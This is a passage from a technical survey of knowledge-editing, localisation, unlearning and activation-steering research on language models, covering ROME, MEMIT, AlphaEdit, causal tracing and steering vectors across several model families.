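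Judging by the diagnostics, a tokenization problem in the scoring is a more likely explanation. Phi-3's tokenizer split the answer "Paris" into two tokens, 29871 and 3681. In the vocabulary that Phi-3 took over from Llama 2, token 29871 is a bare space, and token 3681 is "Paris" with the preceding space already included. If the scoring code expects the bare space first, every city begins with a token that the model almost never writes at that point, so every city gets a tiny probability. Suresh and Hariharan checked for a stray beginning-of-text marker and for misaligned positions, but not for this. Scoring token 3681 alone would quickly show whether this is the cause.

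The edits did change Phi-3. Its zsRE accuracy on unrelated questions fell from 3.2% to 0.01%, although we can't tell from this test whether the edits inserted the facts.

### Where tracing points in newer models

Kwon and colleagues used causal tracing to choose layers separately for each of the three models they edited:

| Model | Layers in the model | Layers chosen by tracing | Approximate depth |
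|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 3–8 | 9–25% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 32 | 9–14 | 28–44% |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 12–17 | 33–47% |

These models are similar in size and come from the same two years, yet Qwen3's traced range begins four layers after Llama 3.1's ends. The rule of thumb that Suresh and Hariharan used would have put the edits in roughly layers 5 to 11 of Qwen3, entirely outside that range. Layer numbers don't transfer between families, and relative depth is a weak guide too.

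The general pattern that Meng and colleagues found in GPT-2 XL has held up better. Park and Jo traced Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5-7B and found that the strongest early effect in both was at the last token of the subject, mainly in the MLPs. In Qwen2.5, attention in the early layers also contributed, but less.

### Beyond 5,000 edits

Suresh and Hariharan continued editing four of the models, up to 10,000 facts. They also tested abilities unrelated to the edits, using benchmarks such as BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. The table shows CounterFact efficacy in percent and the BoolQ score (F1, where 1 is perfect).

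| Model | Efficacy at 2,000 edits | At 5,000 | At 10,000 | BoolQ before editing | At 2,000 | At 5,000 | At 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 99.8 | 48.3 | 97.8 | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| GPT-2 XL | 99.5 | 49.2 | 48.5 | 0.62 | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Llama 3 8B | 99.3 | 49.0 | 69.4 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 97.5 | 48.2 | 47.5 | 0.58 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

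GPT-J's recovery doesn't fit the idea that AlphaEdit's free directions had filled up by 5,000 edits, because adding new facts to a network should not bring back old ones. At 10,000 edits the model failed on only about 220 facts. Even if all of those were among the first 5,000, the model would have got about 96% of the first 5,000 right, although it had apparently lost half of them earlier.

GPT-J's other abilities also seem to have been intact at 5,000 edits, since it scored higher on BoolQ than the unedited model. Llama 3 8B still scored 0.52 on the multi-subject exam MMLU, compared with 0.61 before editing. A model that could only guess between two answers should not score that high. If the ability tests ran on the same edited weights as the CounterFact tests, a fault in the 5,000-edit CounterFact measurement is the more likely explanation for these two models' results.

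Llama 3 8B did break down later. Its MMLU score fell to 0.11 by 10,000 edits, even as its efficacy rose from 49% to 69%. Its F1 score on XSTest, which checks that a model refuses unsafe requests but answers harmless ones that sound unsafe, fell from 0.84 at 5,000 edits to 0.33 at 6,000. The two smallest models stayed at 0.33 on XSTest almost throughout. This stability is weak evidence that they withstood editing, because a model that gives the same answer to every prompt in an evenly split set also scores 0.33 if the F1 is averaged over the two kinds of answer.

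The most worrying result in the table is for Llama 3.2 3B. After 2,000 edits its efficacy was 97.5%, which would pass as a success in most papers on editing, but its BoolQ score had fallen from 0.58 to 0.07 and its MMLU score from 0.54 to 0.09.

Kwon and colleagues found similar losses and a way to reduce them. On Qwen3-8B, 5,000 successive AlphaEdit edits with the usual Wikipedia sample of protected keys cut accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, to 0.2%. Accuracy was 56.6% when the sample came from text that Qwen3 had generated itself from single random tokens. With 20,000 edits in a single batch, accuracy was 10.9% with the Wikipedia sample and 79.9% with the generated text. The editing scores with the generated text were as good or better. The Wikipedia sample evidently protects too little in models trained further to follow instructions, write code and solve maths problems.

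### Mamba

Transformers in other families still have attention and MLPs. Mamba, from 2023, has neither. It reads text from left to right and carries information forward in a state that it updates at each token. Each of its blocks adds to the residual stream the vector

$$o = W_o\,(s \odot g)$$

where $s$ brings in information from earlier tokens, $g$ is a gate that the block computes from the current token alone, and $\odot$ multiplies the two number by number. Two other matrices, $W_a$ and $W_g$, feed $s$ and $g$.

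Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, compared Mamba-2.8b with Pythia-2.8b, a transformer of the same size. Their tracing replaced one subject with another ("Michael Jordan" with "Pelé") instead of adding noise, so that every input was ordinary text. Across 400 facts, it found the same two sites in Mamba as in transformers: the last token of the subject in the early and middle layers, and the end of the prompt in the late layers.

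They could not find an equivalent of the MLP, however. In a transformer, the MLP outputs matter at the subject and hardly at all at the end of the prompt, and no part of Mamba's block specialises in this way. So they searched for the best place to edit by trying ROME on all three matrices, at every layer, with 2,000 CounterFact facts. ROME worked on each matrix over a range of early and middle layers. Editing $W_o$ gave the best overall results. Edits to $W_g$ suddenly failed at some middle layers, and edits to $W_a$ in early layers generalised poorly to reworded prompts.

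Sen Sharma and colleagues speculated that the site at the subject arises because the model reads from left to right. A model can first recognise the subject at the end of its name, and it is useful to look up facts about the subject there. They predicted that other left-to-right models would show the same pattern.

### Masked diffusion models

Masked diffusion models are a test of this idea because they don't process text from left to right. In training, the model learns to restore randomly hidden tokens using the text on both sides. To generate an answer, it predicts a token for every blank at once, fills in only its most confident prediction, and then predicts the remaining blanks again.

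Park and Jo compared two diffusion language models with left-to-right models of the same size. They paired LLaDA-8B, which was trained from scratch, with Llama 3 8B, and Dream-7B, which started from Qwen2.5's weights, with Qwen2.5-7B. Tracing found the same early site in the diffusion models, in the early-to-middle MLPs at the last token of the subject. Dream could have inherited this site from Qwen2.5, but LLaDA could not, so left-to-right reading can't be the only thing that produces it. The effect was weaker, though. On facts about which the paired models were equally confident, LLaDA's peak was 18 to 57% as high as Llama 3's. Park and Jo concluded that diffusion models spread recall over more layers and positions.

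Next they adapted MEMIT with as few changes as possible. To change Lionel Messi's team to "Inter Miami", they put two blanks after the prompt and searched for a value that made the model predict "Inter" in the first and "Miami" in the second. They counted an edit as successful only if the new answer appeared in the generated text, which is stricter than comparing probabilities. For longer answers they used KAMEL, a dataset drawn from Wikidata, with 200 facts for each answer length. The table gives efficacy in percent.

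| Tokens in the answer | Llama 3 | LLaDA | LLaDA, corrected | Qwen2.5 | Dream | Dream, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98 | 92 | – | 100 | 97 | – |
| 2 | 95 | 60 | 87 | 99 | 88 | 99 |
| 3 | 92 | 33 | 76 | 97 | 47 | 90 |
| 4 | 89 | 27 | 73 | 95 | 34 | 80 |

Park and Jo suspected that the search prepared the model only for the state in which every position is blank. Once the model fills in "Inter", it must predict "Miami" from an input that the search never used. To test this, they took edits for which LLaDA predicted every token correctly from the blank state and filled in the first correct token. In 33 to 53% of cases, at least one of the remaining predictions then became wrong. The failed outputs fit this explanation, since most had at least one token of the answer in the right place. For example, one edit produced "dance" instead of "trance".

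The correction changes only the search for the new value. At each step it fills in a random subset of the answer's tokens and has the model predict the rest, so that the value has to work from many partly filled states. It also uses more steps, four times as many for LLaDA, but most of the gain comes from the partly filled states. When Park and Jo gave the original search the same number of steps, it reached 39% on four-token answers, compared with 73% for the corrected version. On three-token answers, filling in random subsets reached 76%, compared with 58.5% for filling in the tokens from left to right.

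The correction also helped with other editors and other models. On LLaDA with four-token answers, AlphaEdit's efficacy rose from 34% to 91%. Three other diffusion models also improved, though the smallest, with 355 million parameters, only rose from 13% to 37%. The diagnosis was useful because it predicted a specific failure and led to a repair that worked on models beyond those used to find the problem.

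LLaDA still gave the corrected four-token answers on only 36% of reworded prompts. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (Guo, Mao and Guo, 2026) offers a reason. Unlike a left-to-right model, LLaDA can attend to words after the subject, and its first attention layer mixes the wording of the question into the vector at the subject. When Guo and colleagues let the subject's tokens read only from the words that specify the relation, such as "plays for", that layer kept 84% of its causal effect. A rewording therefore produces a different key, even though the lookup happens at the same place.

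They responded by computing the key and value from many versions of the same sentence, some with part of the relation hidden. On CounterFact, this raised the paraphrase score from 54% to 68% in LLaDA and from 72% to 99% in Dream. They could also insert the fact in reverse, by hiding the subject and using the new answer as the key. This raised accuracy on reversed questions from 22% to 63% in LLaDA and from 20% to 84% in Dream, while a forward edit alone did not change it. Both models still answered most reworded open-ended questions incorrectly.

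### Mixture-of-experts and reasoning models

The transformers in all these experiments are dense, meaning that each layer has one MLP that processes every token. Many of the largest open-weight models instead use a mixture of experts, in which each layer contains many MLPs, called experts, and a small router sends each token to a few of them. An edit to one expert's matrix would affect only the tokens routed to that expert, so it could fail on a rewording that changed the routing. Park and Jo limit their conclusions to dense models and leave larger, sparse diffusion models to future work.

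Reasoning models raise a different problem. Kwon and colleagues edited one, Qwen3-8B, which can write out its reasoning before it answers, but CounterFact mostly scores the words that come straight after a prompt. A model that reasons at length about the Eiffel Tower has many chances to mention Paris, the Seine or the Champ de Mars, and the edit did not change the model's stored facts about those places.

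## Does knowing where a fact is stored tell us where to edit?

ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit all assume that the best place to change a fact is the place where the model recalls it, but researchers who compared tracing with editing fact by fact found almost no relationship between the two. If the assumption held and the MLP at one layer supplied "Paris" when the model read "Eiffel Tower", writing "Rome" into that layer should work better than editing elsewhere. Some researchers, including Kwon and colleagues, still choose which layer to edit by where the model recalls the fact.

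### A test on 652 facts

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tests whether knowing where a fact is stored tells us where to edit it, starting from a puzzle about GPT-J. ROME edits layer 6 by default because tracing results averaged over many facts point there. When Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts separately, the tracing effect for many of them peaked in other layers, such as 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. Editing layer 6 with ROME still changed those facts.

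They used only CounterFact prompts that GPT-J already completed correctly, about a third of those they tried, so that there was a stored fact to find. For each fact and layer they restored the MLP outputs of five neighbouring layers and recorded what share of the lost probability came back. A tracing effect of 0 means that restoring them did nothing, and 1 means that the right answer recovered fully. They then used ROME to insert a false answer for the same fact at nine different layers, one at a time, and scored each edit by

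$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

where $p$ is the probability of the new answer. If an edit raises "Rome" from 0.02 to 0.97, the score is 0.97.

Facts with a larger tracing effect at layer 6 were very slightly harder to rewrite there, with a correlation of −0.13 between tracing effect and editing success. If edits worked best where the model stores the fact, these facts should have been easier to rewrite. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero.

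Hase and colleagues also asked how much of the variation in rewrite scores each piece of information could predict. The usual measure is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar y)^2}$$

where $y_i$ is the score of one edit, $\hat y_i$ the prediction for it, and $\bar y$ the average over all edits. Predictions no better than the overall average give 0, and perfect predictions give 1. Suppose two edits at one layer score 0.9 and 1.0, and two edits at another score 0.1 and 0.2. Someone who knows only the layer will predict 0.95 for the first pair and 0.15 for the second, which gives an $R^2$ of about 0.98.

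For the real edits, the layer alone gave an $R^2$ of 0.947, and the tracing effect alone gave 0.016. Using both gave 0.948, so tracing explained 0.1 percentage points more of the variance than the layer alone.

ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer except the last, so most of the 94.7% of variance explained by the layer probably comes from the difference between the last layer and the rest. When nearly every edit succeeds, there is also little variation left for tracing to explain. The result is therefore strong evidence that ROME doesn't need to edit the traced layer, but weaker evidence that tracing contains no useful information. Paraphrase scores leave more for tracing to explain, since the layer accounts for only 27.9% of their variance. Tracing added 2.4 points there, compared with 0.1 for edit success, but that is still too little to guide the choice of layer.

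The finding also held for GPT-2 XL, for zsRE, and for a different localisation method that sets MLP outputs to zero and measures the damage. Tracing was no more useful for the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers. Hase and colleagues tested these separately because GPT-J might spread most facts so widely that any layer holds part of them.

### Editing problems that look more like tracing

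Tracing garbles the subject and looks for what restores the right answer, while ROME leaves the subject intact and inserts a wrong answer. Hase and colleagues therefore designed four more editing problems that resemble tracing in different ways. They tried each problem with ROME, MEMIT, and fine-tuning restricted to one layer or to five. The table uses their example prompt, "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in". Its last column gives the largest increase in $R^2$ from tracing across the four editing methods.

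| Problem | Subject | What the edit tries to do | Most that tracing added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error Injection (the original problem) | Normal | Raise the probability of "Sweden" | 0.002 |
| Tracing Reversal | Normal | Raise the answer the model gives when the subject is garbled | 0.015 |
| Fact Erasure | Normal | Lower the probability of "Spain" | 0.003 |
| Fact Amplification | Normal | Raise the probability of "Spain" | 0.011 |
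| Fact Forcing | Garbled | Raise the probability of "Spain" | 0.032 |

The most surprising result is that tracing did not help with Fact Erasure, because knowing where a fact is stored should help delete it. Tracing helped only in Fact Forcing, where it helped a little with fine-tuning but added only 0.003 with ROME. Fact Amplification has the same target as Fact Forcing but a normal subject, so the garbled input seems to be what links Fact Forcing to tracing. Forcing the right answer out of a garbled prompt has no practical use, and even for that problem, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than using tracing to choose the layer.

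### How an edit can work in the wrong layer

Every layer adds to the same residual stream. Hase and colleagues suggest that a strong enough addition at one layer can outweigh what five or ten other layers contribute, whether those layers come before or after it. In their words, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

*KnowledgeDebugger* (Benz, Stöpler and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that fits this idea. Its tool shows the top candidate words in the residual stream after each layer. For "Elon Musk was born in", GPT-2 XL first showed signs of South Africa at layer 39, and "South" became the top candidate at layer 42. After a ROME edit at layer 17, "Germany" was already the top candidate at layer 24. If the edit had simply replaced the stored birthplace, the new answer should have emerged at about the same depth as the old one. An edit at layer 7, the layer tracing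 pointed to for this fact, gave similar results. This is a single fact in an old model, but it suggests that ROME overrides the original memory while leaving much of it in place.

Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing shows where a model's activations carry a piece of information, which is a different question from where to intervene to change the answer. More broadly, they argue that a better understanding of how a model works may not always show how to change its behaviour. Their evidence covers short English prompts and two models with at most six billion parameters.

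### Tracing gives different layers for different wordings

Even someone who trusts tracing has to decide which prompt to trace, and different prompts about the same fact can point to different layers. Benz and colleagues traced the Eiffel Tower's location in GPT-2 XL with three prompts. "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of" pointed to layer 16, "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of" to layer 12, and "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in" to layer 20. Two wordings of the Space Needle's location pointed to layers 18 and 14.

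The prompts with peaks at layers 16 and 20 both begin with "The Eiffel Tower". GPT-2 XL processes text from left to right, so on a clean run it does the same computation at those words in both prompts. The four-layer gap must come from the words after the name or from the random noise that tracing adds. So the peak layer depends partly on how the model uses the information in the rest of the sentence, not only on where it retrieved it.

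Benz and colleagues tried only a few hand-picked prompts and reported that the results tended to fall in a similar region of the model. Such limited evidence is a bigger problem for ROME, which must edit a single layer, than for MEMIT, which spreads its change over several.

Tracing results averaged over many facts are steadier, but whether they identify good editing layers depends on the model. Park and Jo compared average tracing effects with average editing success at each layer of their two diffusion models. The correlation was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream, where edits worked across a much wider range of layers than tracing suggested. Two other localisation methods agreed with tracing in both models, so a fault in tracing is unlikely to explain the mismatch in Dream. Park and Jo chose their editing sites by trying edits at different positions and layers.

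Tracing helped slightly in at least one recent case. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compares ways of choosing which layers to edit in Gemma 3, Google's image-and-text model. Editing the traced layers scored 75.0 on fine-grained generalisation, compared with 70.9 for always editing the last three layers, but fine-grained specificity fell from 19.8 to 17.4. The last three layers are a weak baseline, though. Hase and colleagues had found that ROME did badly in GPT-J only when it edited the last layer, so a fixed block of early-to-middle layers would be a fairer comparison.

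### Do facts sit in particular neurons?

In 2022 Dai and colleagues argued for a more ambitious version of the storage claim, that a model stores each fact in about two to five "knowledge neurons". A neuron here is one of the numbers inside an MLP between its two matrices. The researchers found these neurons by measuring how strongly the right answer's probability responds to each one, and supported the claim by showing that switching them off lowered that probability.

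In *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied the same procedure to grammar rather than facts about the world. In BERT, an older Google transformer, they traced the choice between "this" or "that" and "these" or "those" to two neurons, one for singular and one for plural. The procedure identified the plural neuron for every noun paired with "these" or "those". By the method's standards, grammar was as localised as facts, and in the same upper layers.

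Switching off the plural neuron made plural words such as "several" and "both" less likely. It also made "scattered" less likely, a word that appears more often with plural nouns but can also go with singular ones ("scattered rioting"). So the neuron seems to reflect which words tend to occur together more than the grammatical rule. The edits changed the probabilities but reversed at most 5.2% of the model's choices between the right and the wrong form. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite success rates between 1.7% and 47.9%, depending on the model and dataset. These neurons clearly have some influence on the answer, but most of the decision happens elsewhere in the model.

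Niu and colleagues also repeated causal tracing on grammar and could not distinguish separate early and late sites. They report that many individual facts lack this division too. When they used ROME to make GPT-2 XL recommend a lawyer for a toothache, the model still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain". They conclude that MLPs store patterns of word use, which should not be called "knowledge". The evidence that these patterns are closely tied to particular words is strong, but whether they count as knowledge depends partly on how knowledge is defined.

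They don't share Hase and colleagues' pessimism about mechanisms. They think the problem is that editors looked only at MLP weights, and that a fuller account, including attention and the whole path to the answer, would give better control.

### Looking up a fact and putting it into words

The most direct reply to Hase and colleagues is that tracing was the wrong kind of localisation. In *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024), Guo, Syed and colleagues divide recall into much the same two stages as Meng and colleagues did. MLPs look up a subject's properties, and later components extract the one needed to answer the prompt. Methods such as causal tracing score a component by its effect on the final answer, so Guo, Syed and colleagues expected them to favour the extraction components. An edit there would leave the old fact in the residual stream, where a differently worded question could still retrieve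 it.

They tested this on Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama 3 8B, using a dataset that links 1,567 athletes to basketball, baseball or football. To find the lookup layers, they trained probes to read an athlete's sport from the activations after each layer, and chose the MLPs at the layers where the probes' accuracy rose quickly. This probing method does not work for CounterFact, because the answers don't fall into a few categories. For those facts, they first found the components that act directly on the answer, and then the MLPs that have the largest effect through those components.

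They then fine-tuned only the chosen components to change the sport the models associated with 16 or 64 athletes, while also training on other facts and ordinary text to limit side effects. The localisations they compared had the same number of parameters. All results below are averages over the three models.

- On multiple-choice questions, a format that the edit had not used, edits to the lookup layers gave the new answer more than 40 percentage points more often than any other localisation.
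- Guo and colleagues retrained the edited models on the original sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. With layers chosen by causal tracing, up to 63% of the supposedly forgotten facts came back, compared with about 20% for the lookup layers.
- After edits guided by output tracing, probes on the early layers could still read the original sport almost perfectly. After lookup edits they mostly read the new one.

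The advantage was smaller or absent in other tests. When Guo and colleagues changed the sport of every basketball player at once, most localisations did about equally well, with lookup slightly ahead on multiple choice. On CounterFact, lookup edits held up best when prompts were reworded or made multiple choice. But retraining recovered almost nothing whichever components they edited, so that test did not distinguish between the localisations.

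I see no contradiction between the findings of Guo and colleagues and those of Hase and colleagues. Hase and colleagues mostly tested whether the model gave the new answer to the editing prompt, and edits at nearly every layer pass that test. Guo and colleagues found that the edit location mattered when they changed the question's format and tried to recover the old fact. They also located a stage of processing shared by a set of facts, whereas Hase and colleagues tried to find the best layer for each fact.

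Guo and colleagues included random MLPs and all MLPs among their baselines, but not a fixed block of early-to-middle MLPs, which Hase and colleagues recommend. If the lookup layers mostly fall within that block, editing the block might do nearly as well as editing the lookup layers.

### Does a successful edit show where a behaviour lives?

Researchers often reason in the other direction too. They propose that a component controls a behaviour, edit that component, and count the changed behaviour as confirmation. Wang and Veitch (2025) show in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* how badly this can mislead.

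Their example is truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, a model with 1,024 attention heads. Earlier researchers had trained a probe on each head's output to tell true answers from false ones, and then steered the 16 heads with the most accurate probes. The steering added a mean-difference vector to each chosen head:

$$r \rightarrow r + \alpha\, W\theta$$

Here $r$ is the residual stream, $W$ is the matrix that carries the heads' outputs into it, and $\theta$ holds the vectors for the chosen heads and zeros for the rest. Wang and Veitch repeated this and compared the 16 probed heads with 16 random ones, drawn 16 times. The probed heads did much better, and the random ones often had no visible effect. Most people would take this as solid evidence that truthfulness is located in those heads.

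But the same activations had supplied both the choice of heads and the steering vectors. At a head with a poor probe, the vector is mostly noise, so the edit may fail only because it is a bad edit. The fair comparison is between the best possible edit at each site. Wang and Veitch found it by training, using pairs of truthful and untruthful answers and an objective that makes the truthful one relatively more probable. They trained a rank-one change to $W$, written so that it acts as a steering vector:

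$$r \rightarrow r + (a \cdot o)\, Wb$$

The vector $o$ contains the heads' outputs, and $b$ has the same role as $\theta$, with nonzero entries only for the chosen heads. The product $a \cdot o$ sets the strength for each input, whereas the earlier method used a constant $\alpha$. Training the same change without restricting it to the chosen heads provides a benchmark for the best achievable result.

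Trained edits to the 16 probed heads did about as well as the unrestricted version, and so did trained edits to 16 random heads. Wang and Veitch then tried single heads, in case 16 gave the edit too much freedom. Five of 24 randomly chosen heads matched the unrestricted version on their own, and none of the five had an accurate probe.

A successful edit is evidence for a location only to the extent that the same edit would have failed elsewhere. If five in 24 is typical of the whole model, around 200 of its heads would pass the single-head test, so passing it is very weak evidence about any one of them. The probed heads did keep a small advantage, but only in the probabilities the model assigns to fixed multiple-choice answers, so they may have something to do with what the model represents as true. The counterexample covers one behaviour in one model, and a behaviour that depended on a single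 component might look different. But it shows that researchers have to try other sites before drawing a conclusion from an edit. Likewise, if ROME succeeds at nearly every other layer of GPT-J, its success at layer 6 is no evidence that the model stores its facts there.

### Planting knowledge in known weights

All these studies are limited because nobody knows where an ordinary model really keeps a fact. Tracing might fail as a guide to editing simply because it finds the wrong place. Recent work on unlearning (removing chosen knowledge from a trained model) avoids this problem by planting the knowledge in weights the researchers pick.

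In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) first tested three existing methods for choosing which weights to change, using Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B. The models had to forget questions and answers about some invented authors and remember those about others. Each method picked 10% of the MLPs' value vectors, the vectors that single neurons write into the residual stream. In both models, a random 10% balanced forgetting and remembering better than any of the three methods.

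Then they ran a test in which they knew where the facts were stored. They trained a model on the facts to be remembered, added the facts to be forgotten by changing only a random 10% of the value vectors, and tried to unlearn the added facts in two ways. In one run they could change only the vectors that held those facts, and in the other only a different random 10%. Across four unlearning methods and both models, the average scores for the balance of forgetting and remembering differed by at most 0.007 between the two runs, and no difference was statistically significant, so knowing where the facts were stored gave no advantage.

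Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, reached a more hopeful conclusion. They planted personal details of invented people, such as email addresses, in chosen weights of OLMo models with one and seven billion parameters, while also training the models on ordinary text. They then scored unlearning methods on whether the methods changed those weights, with 0.5 for chance and 1 for perfect. For email addresses in the smaller model, none of the existing methods, including AlphaEdit, scored above 0.515, while a simple method given the location of the right weights scored 0.915.

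This informed method also forgot the targeted details well and kept the rest of the model's knowledge. When Boglioni and colleagues fine-tuned the models on other people's details and prompted them 200 times per person, it leaked the fewest of the deleted email addresses. For phone numbers and driving licences, the best existing method resisted leaking just as well. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of knowing the location, because the informed method used a different training objective from the other methods. Running that objective on the wrong weights, as Lee and colleagues did, would show how much of the advantage came from knowing where to edit.

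Both results can be right. Lee and colleagues measured what the model could still produce immediately after unlearning, while the advantage in *LACUNA* was clearest when someone tried to recover the knowledge. Guo and colleagues also saw their largest gains when the format changed or the model was retrained. So location may matter more for whether an edit lasts than for whether it works at first, although three studies with different methods are weak evidence.

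Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026) make the sharpest case against relying on location in *Storage Is Not Strategy*. They planted 36 facts in Qwen2.5-7B, either in the model's own weights or in a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights. Their locator identified which of the two held a fact almost perfectly, scoring 0.98 on the same kind of scale. Yet unlearning through the adapter worked better for 35 of the 36 facts, wherever they had been planted. The place where a fact was stored was also the better place to unlearn it in only 17 of the 36 cases, about what chance would give. As with layers in GPT-J, one option was better for nearly every fact, so knowing where a particular fact was stored did not help in choosing where to unlearn it.

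Qian and colleagues propose choosing which weights to edit by using gradients to estimate how the planned update would affect the target and everything else. On Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 2B, this method clearly beat several localisation methods, but it beat a random choice of weights by only 0.005 and 0.007, whereas its largest lead over any method was 0.30. In the same comparison, random choice did better than seven of the nine other methods.

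### Where knowledge of mechanisms has helped

Hase and colleagues accept that tracing helped ROME by drawing attention to the last token of the subject's name. ROME works better on average when it edits there than at other tokens. Editing tests showed that MLPs were a better target than attention, although both can have large tracing effects. But these results are averages, and Hase and colleagues point out that nobody had checked whether tracing predicts the best token for each individual fact.

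Knowing how a model produces its answer has been a better guide to editing than knowing where it stores the fact. Park and Jo's repair for diffusion models came from noticing that the model fills in its answer one token at a time, and it worked without new information about where facts are stored.

Some searches for a location have also succeeded when the aim was to remove a whole concept. Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, identified MLP vectors that hold information about a concept. Existing unlearning methods barely changed these vectors, but deleting them removed the knowledge. This seems to conflict with Lee and colleagues' finding that the true region was no better than a random one. However, the tasks differ, because Hong and colleagues destroyed the vectors, whereas fine-tuning elsewhere can cancel out a vector's contribution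 while leaving the vector intact.

Researchers can also study how much a fact's representation overlaps with others without knowing where the fact is stored. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) keeps the data and the unlearning methods fixed and varies only the model. With all three methods tested, models in which the unwanted knowledge was more separate from the rest lost less of what they were meant to retain. Measuring overlap could warn an editor before they start that a particular model is likely to be damaged, though it wouldn't show which layer to change.

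## Do steering methods work on models they were not developed on?

Steering doesn't depend on a fact being stored in one matrix, so it avoids some of the problems with weight edits. But each steering method makes its own assumptions about what happens inside a model, and its inventors usually checked those assumptions on a few models. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) reran three well-known methods on up to 36 models. The methods worked on some models and failed on others, and a scoring error had inflated one of the original results.

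### Four recipes

**The mean-difference vector.** Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, built steering vectors from multiple-choice questions. One question tells the model that its developers want it to use more slang and asks whether it consents. Answer (A) accepts the change and (B) refuses it. The researchers ran the model twice on each question, once with the letter that matched the behaviour they wanted and once with the other letter. They recorded the residual stream at that letter after layer $L$, subtracted the second vector from the first, and averaged over all the questions:

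$$v = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(p,\,c_+,\,c_-)\in D}\big[h_L(p,c_+) - h_L(p,c_-)\big]$$

Here $p$ is a question, and $c_+$ and $c_-$ are the matching and non-matching letters. The two prompts differ by a single letter, so most of the question's contribution cancels out. The researchers add a multiple of $v$ at every token after the prompt.

In a test of every layer of two Llama 2 chat models, steering worked best around layer 13 in the 7-billion-parameter version and layer 14 or 15 in the 13-billion one. When a user suggested eating only dessert, the smaller model called it a great idea if the sycophancy vector was added, and warned about sugar and fat if it was subtracted. The multiple-choice results were less consistent. In the larger model, adding the vector for corrigibility (accepting correction) raised the average probability of the answer matching that behavior from 0.57 to 0.83, but adding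 the sycophancy vector lowered it from 0.63 to 0.60. The method is still in standard use, for example in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026).

**Function vectors.** A language model given the prompt "hot: cold, tall: short, big:" will usually continue with "small", although the prompt never mentions opposites. This is an example of in-context learning. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) looked for the attention heads that carry the task from the examples to the end of the prompt.

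1. For each head, they averaged its output at the last token over many prompts that demonstrate the task. Call this average $\bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j}$ for head $j$ in layer $\ell$ and task $t$.
2. They shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer showed a task, and ran the model again with one head's output replaced by its average. The head's score is the rise in the probability of the right answer.
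3. They averaged the scores over all tasks, kept the set $\mathcal{A}$ of heads with the highest ones, and added up those heads' average outputs:

$$v_t = \sum_{(\ell,j)\in\mathcal{A}} \bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j}$$

Step 2 is similar to causal tracing, but applied to a task instead of a fact. They built $v_t$ from 10 of the 448 heads in GPT-J and 100 of the 5,120 in Llama 2 70B, then added it to the residual stream at the last token of a prompt with no examples, about a third of the way through the network. On questions that the models could answer with ten examples, adding $v_t$ raised accuracy without examples from 5.5% to 57.5% in GPT-J and from 8.2% to 83.8% in Llama 2 70B.

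**Task vectors.** Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, skipped the search for heads. They gave the model a prompt such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Plum →" and copied the entire residual stream at the last arrow after layer $L$. They then ran the model on "Corn →" alone and overwrote the vector at the arrow with the copy $\theta$:

$$h_L \leftarrow \theta$$

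The vector $\theta$ is computed with a dummy query, "Plum", so that it doesn't contain the answer for "Corn". The later layers then have to produce "Yellow" from $\theta$ and "Corn", because the examples are gone. Across 18 tasks and seven models (three sizes each of Llama 1 and Pythia, plus GPT-J), the models kept 80 to 90% of the accuracy they had with examples, compared with 10 to 20% when they had neither the examples nor the vector.

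**DoLa.** Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *DoLa*, change only how the next-token probabilities are computed, so DoLa is steering in a looser sense than the other recipes. The residual stream has the same length after every layer, so the model's final output step can also be applied to an earlier layer's vector, to see which token the model would predict if it stopped there. Researchers call this the logit lens. Let $q_j$ be the probabilities read from layer $j$, and $q_N$ those from the last layer. From a range of candidate layers, DoLa picks the layer $M$ whose probabilities differ most from $q_N$, and scores each token by

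$$F(x) = \log\frac{q_N(x)}{q_M(x)}$$

It drops tokens to which the last layer assigns very low probability, then converts the remaining scores to probabilities with a softmax.

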